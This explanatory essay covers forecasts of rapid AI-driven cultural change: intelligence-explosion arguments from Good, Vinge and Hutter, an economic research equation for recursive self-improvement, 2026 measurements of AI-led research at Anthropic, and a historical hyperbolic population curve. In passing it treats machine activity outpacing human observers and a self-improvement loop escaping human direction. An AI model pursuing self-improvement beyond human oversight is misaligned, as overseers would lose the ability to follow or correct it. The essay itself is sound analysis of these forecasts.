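# Rapid cultural transitions driven by machine intelligence, and how long-run predictions of them can be tested

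## What is predicted and what counts as a fast cultural transition

A rapid cultural transition driven by machine intelligence is a hypothetical change in civilisation, on the scale of the move to farming or to industry, that would take years or decades rather than the centuries or millennia those changes took. Machine intelligence means computer systems that do the kind of work people do by thinking, whether as single programs or as groups of agents. Writers have predicted such a transition since the early twentieth century, at first based on the general acceleration of technology and later on the prospect of thinking machines. The prediction is hard to test, partly because people mean different things by it. Some mean the growth of the economy, others mean the pace of science, and a few mean only that the future has become impossible to foresee.

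### Culture and cultural transitions

Culture consists of knowledge, skills, norms, tools and institutions that people learn from others rather than inherit genetically. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science has a similarly broad definition, which includes beliefs, languages and anything else that spreads by imitation, language or teaching. Richerson and Boyd, two founders of the modern theory of cultural evolution, defined culture more narrowly, as information that affects behaviour and that individuals acquire from other members of their species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats their definition as typical of the field. Taken literally, it excludes whatever a student learns from a chatbot. It could be read to include what a chatbot relays from human writing, but not something new that the machine has worked out, which is the case that matters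 here. Defining culture as what people learn from others, without requiring that the others be human, avoids this problem.

Cultural evolution is change in culture through variation, transmission and selection. New traits appear, people learn them, and some spread while others vanish. Few researchers think that cultural traits copy themselves as genes do, and some critics reject even a looser analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fracchia and Lewontin argue that culture has no counterpart to reproduction or natural selection, and that attempts to find one leave out power relations and the particular histories of groups. In this theory, the speed of change depends partly on who learns from whom. Human genes pass only from parent to child, whereas a skill can also pass from a teacher to a pupil or between people of the same age. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science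 notes that transmission between peers changes a population faster than transmission from parents does.

Many animals have traditions, but cumulative culture seems distinctive of humans. It builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Powered flight, for example, went from the Wright brothers to the moon landing in 66 years. Researchers disagree about how much the term should require. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, separated core criteria, which other species may meet, from extended criteria that only humans are so far known to meet. The core criteria, as *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* lists them, are that behaviour changes, the change is passed on by social learning, performance improves, and these steps repeat. The extended criteria include traits depending on one another to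 work, branching into different lines, and recombining into new ones. Requiring that a trait exceed what one individual could invent is stricter than the core criteria. *Cumulative culture in nonhumans* describes a survey, mostly of primates, that applied this requirement and found no nonhuman species that met it.

A cultural transition is a lasting change in how a society produces, passes on and selects its culture. It resembles the major evolutionary transitions that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry described in biology, which include the origins of the genetic code, sexual reproduction and human language. Some biologists characterise these as changes in how organisms store, transmit or interpret inherited information. Farming, writing and industry are the usual historical cases of cultural transition. Farming tied people to land and changed which skills were worth teaching. Writing moved knowledge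 from memory into records that strangers could search, annotate and correct. Industry shifted skilled work from hands to machines and, in time, made invention a regular occupation. New products alone, such as a faster aeroplane, change culture without meeting this definition. A society in which machines came to design most of the aeroplanes and teach most of the engineers would meet it, because the way it produces culture and passes it on would have changed.

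### Three measures of speed

The most familiar measure is the doubling time of economic output. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one that grows by 10% a year doubles in a little over seven. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, presented an extreme scenario in a lecture at the IMF and World Bank meetings of October 2026. In it, US output rises from $30.77 trillion to roughly $44 trillion by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). At that pace, 43% in four years, an economy doubles in just under eight years. Statistical offices already publish the figures needed to calculate doubling times, at least for recent times. The measure's weakness is that output can double when people make twice as much of the same thing, with little change in what they know or how they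 live.

Another measure is how many years of past progress fit into one year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) claim that AI could bring "a century in a decade", or about ten years of progress at the old rate in each calendar year. They illustrate this by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this compressed history, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb around 200 days later, astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Because people would not speed up along with the technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe the same century with technology advancing at its actual pace but everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

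MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their argument for the claim with the supply of research labour. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI systems of a given ability that developers can run has been growing about 25-fold a year, because the systems become ten times cheaper to run and the available hardware increases two and a half times. While AI contributes little to research, this growth has little effect on total research effort. Once AI research effort equals human research effort, which they think likely within two decades, the total starts to grow at roughly the same rate as AI research effort.

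Ten times the research effort would give less than ten times the progress, because each field becomes harder as researchers use up its easier discoveries, and researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in their model and calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade, or nearly double every year. Their conservative scenario assumes that the largest training runs can't grow any further and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year in that scenario, or ten-million-fold in ten years, which in their model produces more than three hundred years of progress.

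This large margin covers only thinking, and research also needs laboratories, materials and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, and they still judge a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not" unless the world agrees to slow down. They assume this allowance is enough and offer no measurement to support it. If a drug trial takes five years however well its designers think, even a millionfold increase in thinking would do little for that trial. They reply that abundant thought would produce better experiments, good simulations and new uses for old data. They add that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth while medicine stood still. But if most of the progress were in mathematics, the prediction could come true while ordinary life changed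 little.

The share of people whose way of life changes within a generation directly measures change in ordinary life. By this standard, the older transitions were slow. Farming took thousands of years to spread, so only a small part of humanity gave up foraging for it in any one generation, and for most of the history of writing only a minority could read. The measure tracks adoption rather than invention, and unlike the other two, it has a ceiling of 100%. It also requires deciding what counts as a changed way of life, since asking a machine for recipes changes a person's life much less than losing the occupation they trained for.

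### Transformationalists and skeptics

The idea that history accelerates is older than the computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) begins with the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 used the doubling rate of coal extraction as a guide to technical progress and proposed a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to thought. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that John von Neumann had spoken of technology approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The term, which in mathematics describes a point where a curve reaches infinity, came to mean in this literature a point at which change becomes too fast for present models of human affairs to apply. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that machines designing better machines could produce such change. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist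 and novelist, argued in 1983 that the singularity was inevitable. By 1993 he was also citing competition as a cause, arguing that nobody who expected so large an advantage would hold back. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered the objection that technologies level off by arguing that each one follows an S-curve but its successor climbs more steeply, so the whole sequence keeps growing exponentially.

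Fisher and Severini, who work on politics at Georgetown University, divide the present debate into two camps. Transformationalists hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and skeptics doubt that AI can or will do so. The division does not depend on whether the change would be good or bad. Within each camp they distinguish strong and weak positions. Strong transformationalists regard the change as inevitable; Kurzweil has called it our destiny. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, regard it as probable, in his case provided that present trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. Fisher and Severini suspect that the weak position borrows from the strong one. Bostrom took his dates from surveys of experts, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, so people already persuaded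 that the subject mattered may have dominated the answers.

Weak skeptics also want to model long-run change, but they dispute the model. Theodore Modis, who has fitted S-curves to many historical series, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology over long periods. The philosopher Margaret Boden takes this view, and the economist Daron Acemoglu declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead. The weak positions are more useful for testing, because a claim of inevitability has no deadline and a refusal to forecast provides no number to compare with the outcome.

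According to Fisher and Severini, the camps disagree on three questions that technical knowledge of AI does not settle. The first is whether intelligence outside biology is possible, and whether we could recognise it. The second is what time span a forecaster can reasonably use, since Kurzweil's curve begins with the Big Bang and Acemoglu's forecast covers a decade. The third is the direction of technological growth, which they say depends on whether innovations or bottlenecks (obstacles to further innovation) grow faster. If bottlenecks grow faster, the result is stagnation. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. If innovations grow faster, each advance makes the next one easier and the world heads towards a singularity.

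Fisher and Severini conclude that none of these questions has an answer open to scientific proof. That seems right about the time frame but too strong about the rest. Whether machines are genuinely intelligent matters less when a prediction concerns the work they do, because that work can be observed whatever one thinks of their inner nature. There are also data on growth. Fisher and Severini themselves cite a study by Bloom and colleagues in which research productivity halves roughly every 13 years, so research effort must double over the same period to keep progress constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept such diminishing returns and build them into their model, which is why it requires a 600-fold increase. The two sides therefore agree on more of the evidence than their labels suggest. Past data cannot show whether the old relation between effort and progress would hold if research effort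 multiplied every year.

### Accounts and predictions

An account describes how a transition could happen, while a prediction states what people will observe and when. They often appear together, but either can appear alone. Vinge in 1983 made a prediction with hardly any account, because he thought the technical route to the singularity could not yet be predicted and was not important. *AI 2027*, a scenario that circulated widely in 2025, is mainly an account. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls granting that its story was conceivable but thinking it far more probable that events would go otherwise. His objection is sound, but it applies to every detailed story about the future, because each added detail can turn out differently. Such a story's central claim can be right even if most of its details are wrong.

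A testable prediction needs a measurable outcome, which several announcements in 2026 lacked. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said the same that month, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity only in the "foothills". Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, points out that these men use one word for different positions. The replies he collects show how little there was to check. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met, and Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where people inside may be unable to tell when they crossed over. Shivam observes that people can in principle check the threshold of recursive self-improvement, in which a system builds its own better successor without human direction.

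Clark's forecast of May 2026 comes much closer to being testable because it gives an outcome, a date and a probability. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he gave a 30% probability by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI system could train a more powerful successor with no human involved. However, "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, and someone would have to decide how to compare the power of two systems. The probability tells readers how surprised to be by the outcome. One failure cannot refute a forecast of 60%, but forecasters can grade many such forecasts together using formulas called scoring rules. In October, Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to "become possible" in 2027 than in 2028, as NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By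 2027* (2026) reports. This newer statement is bolder but harder to grade, because it gives no probability and something can be possible without anyone having done it.

Clark's economic scenario, by contrast, puts US output at $44 trillion in 2030 but gives no probability. It also depends on certain conditions. *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (Report, 2026) mentions one, that the technology keeps improving. If output falls well short of $44 trillion, the scenario's defenders can say that the conditions did not hold.

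The remaining requirement is that a rival view predicts a different outcome. Transformationalists and most skeptics would both safely predict that AI models will score higher on some examination next year, so that prediction does nothing to separate them. Modis provided a better case in 2005, when he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of users to settle at around 72%. Anyone who thought adoption would continue expected a higher share. Fisher and Severini put the US share at about 92% and still rising. Modis had called his figure notional, which softens the failure, but actual adoption clearly diverged from his curve.

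The century-in-a-decade claim meets some of these requirements. It comes with a rough probability and has an obvious alternative, that progress continues at its past rate. But its ten years begin when AI research effort matches human effort, which no existing instrument records, and there is no agreed unit for a year of progress. Before the claim can be shown false, someone has to choose an index of progress, establish how fast it rose over the last century, and specify what observation would mark the start of the ten years.

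## Self-improving machines and the intelligence explosion

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, centuries of progress happen in a decade even though AI does not speed up its own improvement. The theory of the intelligence explosion adds that feedback loop, in which machines do the research that improves machines and their capability grows rapidly as a result. The idea is more than sixty years old, and for most of that time people argued about it from definitions and analogies. Economists have since expressed it as an equation, and in 2026 one AI company began publishing relevant figures.

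### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. In his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

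Good's machine is by definition better than everyone at everything, including designing machines, so a critic has to doubt either that people can build one or that an explosion would follow. Good thought that building one required a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. If people did build one, it should be able to design a better machine, since it would be a better designer than they are, unless nothing better is possible. But a series of improvements need not amount to an explosion. If the second machine adds half of the first one's ability, the third a quarter, the fourth an eighth, and so on, then every machine designs a better successor but none ever reaches twice the ability of the first. Good's premises allow for gains that shrink in this way, and for improvements that each take longer to find than the one before.

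Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They cite Good's "unquestionably" as an example of assuming that fully automating AI research is enough for a runaway. In their models it is not enough, because ideas can become harder to find and a shortage of another input can hold up the process.

The definition is also stricter than the argument requires, because machines could speed up AI research long before they outdid everyone at law or poetry. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question that has a numerical answer, at least in principle. He asked about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself.

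### Competition

Good's argument concerns what a machine could do. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, added a reason why people would build it even if they were afraid of it. He argued that every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that abstains falls behind while its rivals develop the technology anyway. Vinge concluded that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, so competition would favour machines without those rules.

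This argument explains why research would continue, but not why the resulting machines would improve themselves quickly. It also assumes that nobody can check whether a rival is holding back. If rivals could check, each could slow down without losing ground. Anthropic agreed with part of Vinge's reasoning in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company argued that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who leads, but it called for a verifiable mechanism that would let laboratories in several countries slow down together. Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and feared it. Whether he was right depends largely on whether governments can inspect AI development well enough to enforce an agreement, which he did not consider in that passage.

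### Speed and intelligence

One version of the argument concerns speed alone. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) traces it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short statement of it by Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines as able as human researchers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Hutter grants that physics probably forbids infinite speed, but argues that present computers are so far from the physical limits that even the finite version would be an enormous change.

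Hutter calls this a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence itself rises far beyond the human level. Vinge had made much the same distinction by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would ever arrive at a human insight.

To separate the two, Hutter imagines a society of software minds (the insiders) watched by ordinary people (the outsiders). If extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their virtual surroundings equally, they notice no change in their own world, because their thoughts still keep pace with it. If they look out at the human world, it seems to slow down and eventually stop, and the people in it look slower but no stupider. Events inside become too fast for the outsiders to follow. For a while the outsiders can record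 events and study them in slow motion, with a growing backlog, but later they can measure only coarse statistics. Hutter adds that an efficient society would compress its information, and that perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise, so the outsiders might watch an intelligence explosion without being able to recognise it.

If the extra computing power goes into more minds instead of faster ones, each mind stays about as intelligent as before. The society might invent things faster, but Hutter doubts that it would grow more intelligent, even when viewed as a single organism. He sees no clear relation between the number of people who take part in a decision and the intelligence of the result. This matters for present systems because running many copies of a model at once is one of the easiest ways to use more computers.

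Hutter admits that his scenarios are caricatures. The machines of 2026 work on human projects, in human languages, for customers who want results, so outsiders can measure a good deal of what they do. His warning about scales is harder to dismiss. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, so no player can exceed a certain level of intelligence at that game. Chess also has a perfect strategy, although no computer can calculate it. If a chess program's intelligence rises steadily towards this maximum, which Hutter sets at 1, nothing dramatic happens on that scale. But if an observer measures intelligence I as 1/(1 − I), the same program reaches infinity on the day it reaches 1 on the first scale. Anyone who reports an explosion on some index of machine intelligence therefore has to justify choosing that index.

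### The research equation

Economists have a way of studying the loop that does not require a theory of intelligence. Their standard equation for research, which Cunningham and colleagues take from work by Charles Jones in 1995, relates the level of technology, A, to the amount of research effort, L:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which technology improves and c is a constant. In AI research, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. For example, Cunningham and colleagues write that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

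The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ were 1, twice the effort would produce twice the progress. Economists usually expect less, because of duplicated work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the effort multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

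(dA/dt)/A = c × L^λ / A^β

The left side is now the proportional growth rate. If research effort stays fixed and β is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises. Steady growth then requires ever more research effort. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Suppose machines do the research, and better technology makes proportionally more research effort available, so that L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Each advance raises the growth rate if λ/β exceeds 1 and lowers it if λ/β is below 1. If λ/β is exactly 1, technology doubles at a constant interval. In general, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

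With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a doubling of technology also doubles machine research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. The added difficulty divides it by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. The growth rate therefore rises by about 7%, and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take seven and a half years. After about fifteen years the equation gives an infinite level of technology. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and a sign that the equation must have stopped applying before then.

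If β is 0.8 and λ is still 0.6, the added difficulty divides the pace by 1.74. The extra machine effort no longer makes up for it, and each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. Ten doublings take about twenty years, and the tenth takes three and a half of those years. There is no explosion, even though machines still do all the research and technology never stops improving.

A difference of 0.3 in one exponent therefore separates an explosion from a slowdown, and nobody can observe that exponent directly. In this equation, the speed argument's four-year countdown corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so it assumes that researchers never duplicate work and that discoveries never become harder.

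### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β indirectly from past growth rates. If technology and research effort have both grown at constant rates, the extra effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty. The ratio then equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that research effort, a weighted mixture of staff and computing power, does too. This gives a ratio of 1, which is exactly on the dividing line.

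Cunningham and colleagues list several widely differing estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Some cover only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest phase of training, and others cover the whole process of building a model. The table gives the ratio each estimate implies if research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied λ/β |
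|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the value Cunningham and colleagues use | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Estimates of staff growth at the leading companies range from twofold to threefold a year, and outsiders do not know how the companies divide their research budgets between people and computers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is therefore growing more than threefold a year, the true ratio is lower than in the table.

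For the economy as a whole, the ratio looks much less favorable to an explosion. In Bloom and colleagues' study, research effort doubles every 13 years, which means it grows a little over 5% a year. If technology improves by 2% a year in return, the ratio is just under 0.4. On these figures, AI research could keep accelerating while most other research did not.

A ratio of 1 would be enough only if research effort rose in proportion to technology. Machines still do only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly effort currently responds to technology. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. On the estimates they use, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. They calculate that each point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration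 to continue without further growth in human staff or computing power. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

The next tripling of efficiency requires about three times the research effort. The previous tripling provides that increase at 15% a point, but does not quite double the effort at 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop has been strengthening but is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they do not rule out that it soon will be.

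The conclusion depends heavily on the ratio of 1. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year and the other values stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the present 9% would already exceed. With the 2.5-fold estimate, the threshold rises to about 18%. Hutter's worry about scales matters less here than the missing data, because the choice of scale for capability cancels out of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending and how many technical advances AI produces. They also suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but concede that it would be expensive.

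### Bottlenecks

The equation already includes diminishing returns, as β. The usual reply is that machine researchers can multiply faster than problems get harder, and the estimates above don't settle whether they can. A ceiling is a separate problem because adding researchers can't raise it. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues reply that other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. They therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at improving and progress then slows until the rest improves.

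That wait could severely limit gains in efficiency. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8. Making it a hundred times more efficient raises the factor only to 1.98, and no improvement can take it past 2.

Limited computing power may be the most serious obstacle, because machine researchers need it both to run and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for the final training of its models and the other 90% for experiments. If ideas have little value until someone tests them, a million machine researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative price of labour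 and computing power to estimate how far one can replace the other in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. The supply of computing power is also growing. The stock of AI chips increases about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more. This is a good reason to expect continued growth, but it makes the explosion depend on factories and power stations, which take longer to build than software does.

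Experiments, including training runs, also take time. Besides MacAskill and Moorhouse's reply about better experiments, defenders of a fast explosion can answer that researchers could test ideas on small models, which train quickly. But Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimates are the lowest two in the table, found faster progress at the largest scale than at small scale, so some of the most valuable improvements may be hard to find without large, slow and costly runs.

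The remaining objection is that people will still have to do some of the work. If they keep a tenth of it and machines do the rest instantly, the whole job gets at most ten times faster, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. The Next Web reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as its model Claude writes more of the code. Machines may learn to review code too, and a company has a strong incentive to automate whatever slows it down. It is less clear whether machines can also choose what to work on, a skill researchers call taste. Si and colleagues found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, while Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

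Some critics object that intelligence itself has limited uses. Small errors in a forecast grow over time, so predicting further ahead can require exponentially more data and computation, and a much greater mind might see only slightly further than a human one. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. His evidence includes amateur forecasters who outperformed professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. He also stresses that skill develops only where feedback is good. Weather forecasters become expert because they face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts often never find out. AI research is closer to weather forecasting, since researchers can measure whether a new algorithm lowers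 the cost of training. That supports the case for an explosion in AI research, but it also suggests that the gains might not extend to subjects where nobody can quickly check an answer.

### The evidence of 2026

Benchmarks show that AI systems have become much better at research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But as Anthropic acknowledges, a system can pass such tests without speeding up work at any actual laboratory. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect real automation. They propose tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

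Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic placed its research work on this scale by examining internal records, including Slack messages. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

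The rise is steep, but the company was measuring itself, and it used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The index also measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work goes. If the 26% of the work that Claude led had previously taken 26% of the time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times faster. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks on which people and AI collaborate. Companies might also give AI a lot of work that nobody would have bothered to do before, which would raise the index but do little for progress.

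Productivity figures have similar problems. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a fourfold gain that Anthropic reported with its model Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite an eightfold rise, between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, in the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day. These figures all show increases, but they differ too much to all be measuring the same thing, and lines of code are a poor measure of discovery.

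The most direct evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was able to examine internal data and interview Anthropic's staff. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In September, Anthropic had reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report that accompanies the model) that it found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, although Mowshowitz notes that it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

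Part of the difference comes from which models one counts. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and outsiders cannot test those. Earlier in 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large and unrepeatable increase in training computing power might have produced the apparent acceleration. METR had the access needed to examine such explanations, but its readers do not. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence allowed several interpretations.

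Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it is hard to tell exactly how much. The competition Vinge described has an effect here that he did not discuss, because it gives a company the most reason to withhold the evidence that would best test the theory.

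METR's result and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues are compatible, because AI could double the pace of research once without that doubling leading to another. At λ = 0.6, doubling the pace requires only about a threefold rise in effective research effort. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the pace to keep rising even when staff and computing power stop growing, and no leading company has stopped adding either. McCandlish reports that METR thinks the pace could accelerate further by default, but that it also concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Mowshowitz says that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

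### From faster AI research to a changed culture

Irving John Good thought that an intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Several things have to happen before an explosion in AI research could have that effect.

For self-improvement to drive a rapid cultural transition, the machines' abilities must extend beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Self-improvement requires only the narrow ones. Machines could therefore become extremely good at optimising software, and at coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while improving much more slowly at everything else. Sotala's point about feedback also applies here, since the occupations he lists as having poor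 expert performance include court judges, student admissions staff and personnel selectors. People in these jobs help to decide which norms a society enforces and who learns what. Machines that learn from feedback would face the same shortage of it in this work.

People must then use what the machines can do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may be poor forecasters of a technology changing this quickly, and a survey about the past is weak evidence about systems that did not yet exist. Even so, there is a large gap between these answers and a doubling in the pace of AI development, and it could persist for legal and political reasons after the technical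 obstacles have gone.

Finally, widespread use would have to change how society produces, passes on and selects its culture. Part of this has begun inside one AI company, where machines now lead a quarter of the work that produces its technical knowledge. The argument gives very little basis for predicting such changes elsewhere. Vinge predicted that ideas would spread ever faster as the singularity approached. His own radical ideas had once taken decades to become commonplace and now seemed to take about eighteen months, though he conceded that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Measurements of AI research cannot show whether the wider culture will change either, because machine capability could double every few months while most children went on learning from the same parents, teachers and friends as before. Neither Good's premises nor the research equation gives a way to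 estimate how likely that outcome is.

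## Growth models fitted to all of human history, and how well they predict

The research equation depends on exponents that nobody can yet measure well. Some researchers have tried to judge whether a sudden change is likely without asking how machines might cause it. They fit a curve to thousands of years of data on population or economic output and extend it into the future. Unlike most arguments about future machines, such a curve can be tested with a hindcast, in which a researcher makes a forecast using only data up to some past date and checks it against what happened next.

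### A population curve that reached infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, calculated in the journal *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Their argument began with how animals multiply. In most species crowding slows growth, because individuals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with its surroundings and grows faster. In their equation, the population N grows at the rate

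dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

where a and k are constants estimated from the data. The solution is

N = K / (T − t)^k

where t is the date, K is another constant, and T is the date at which the denominator reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level reached, so the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Under exponential growth, the population doubles at a constant interval and never becomes infinite.

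Von Foerster and his colleagues used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit put T at 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), K at 179 billion and k at 0.99. Because k is so close to 1, the formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until T. It gives about 3 billion people sixty years before T, 18 billion ten years before and 179 billion one year before. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

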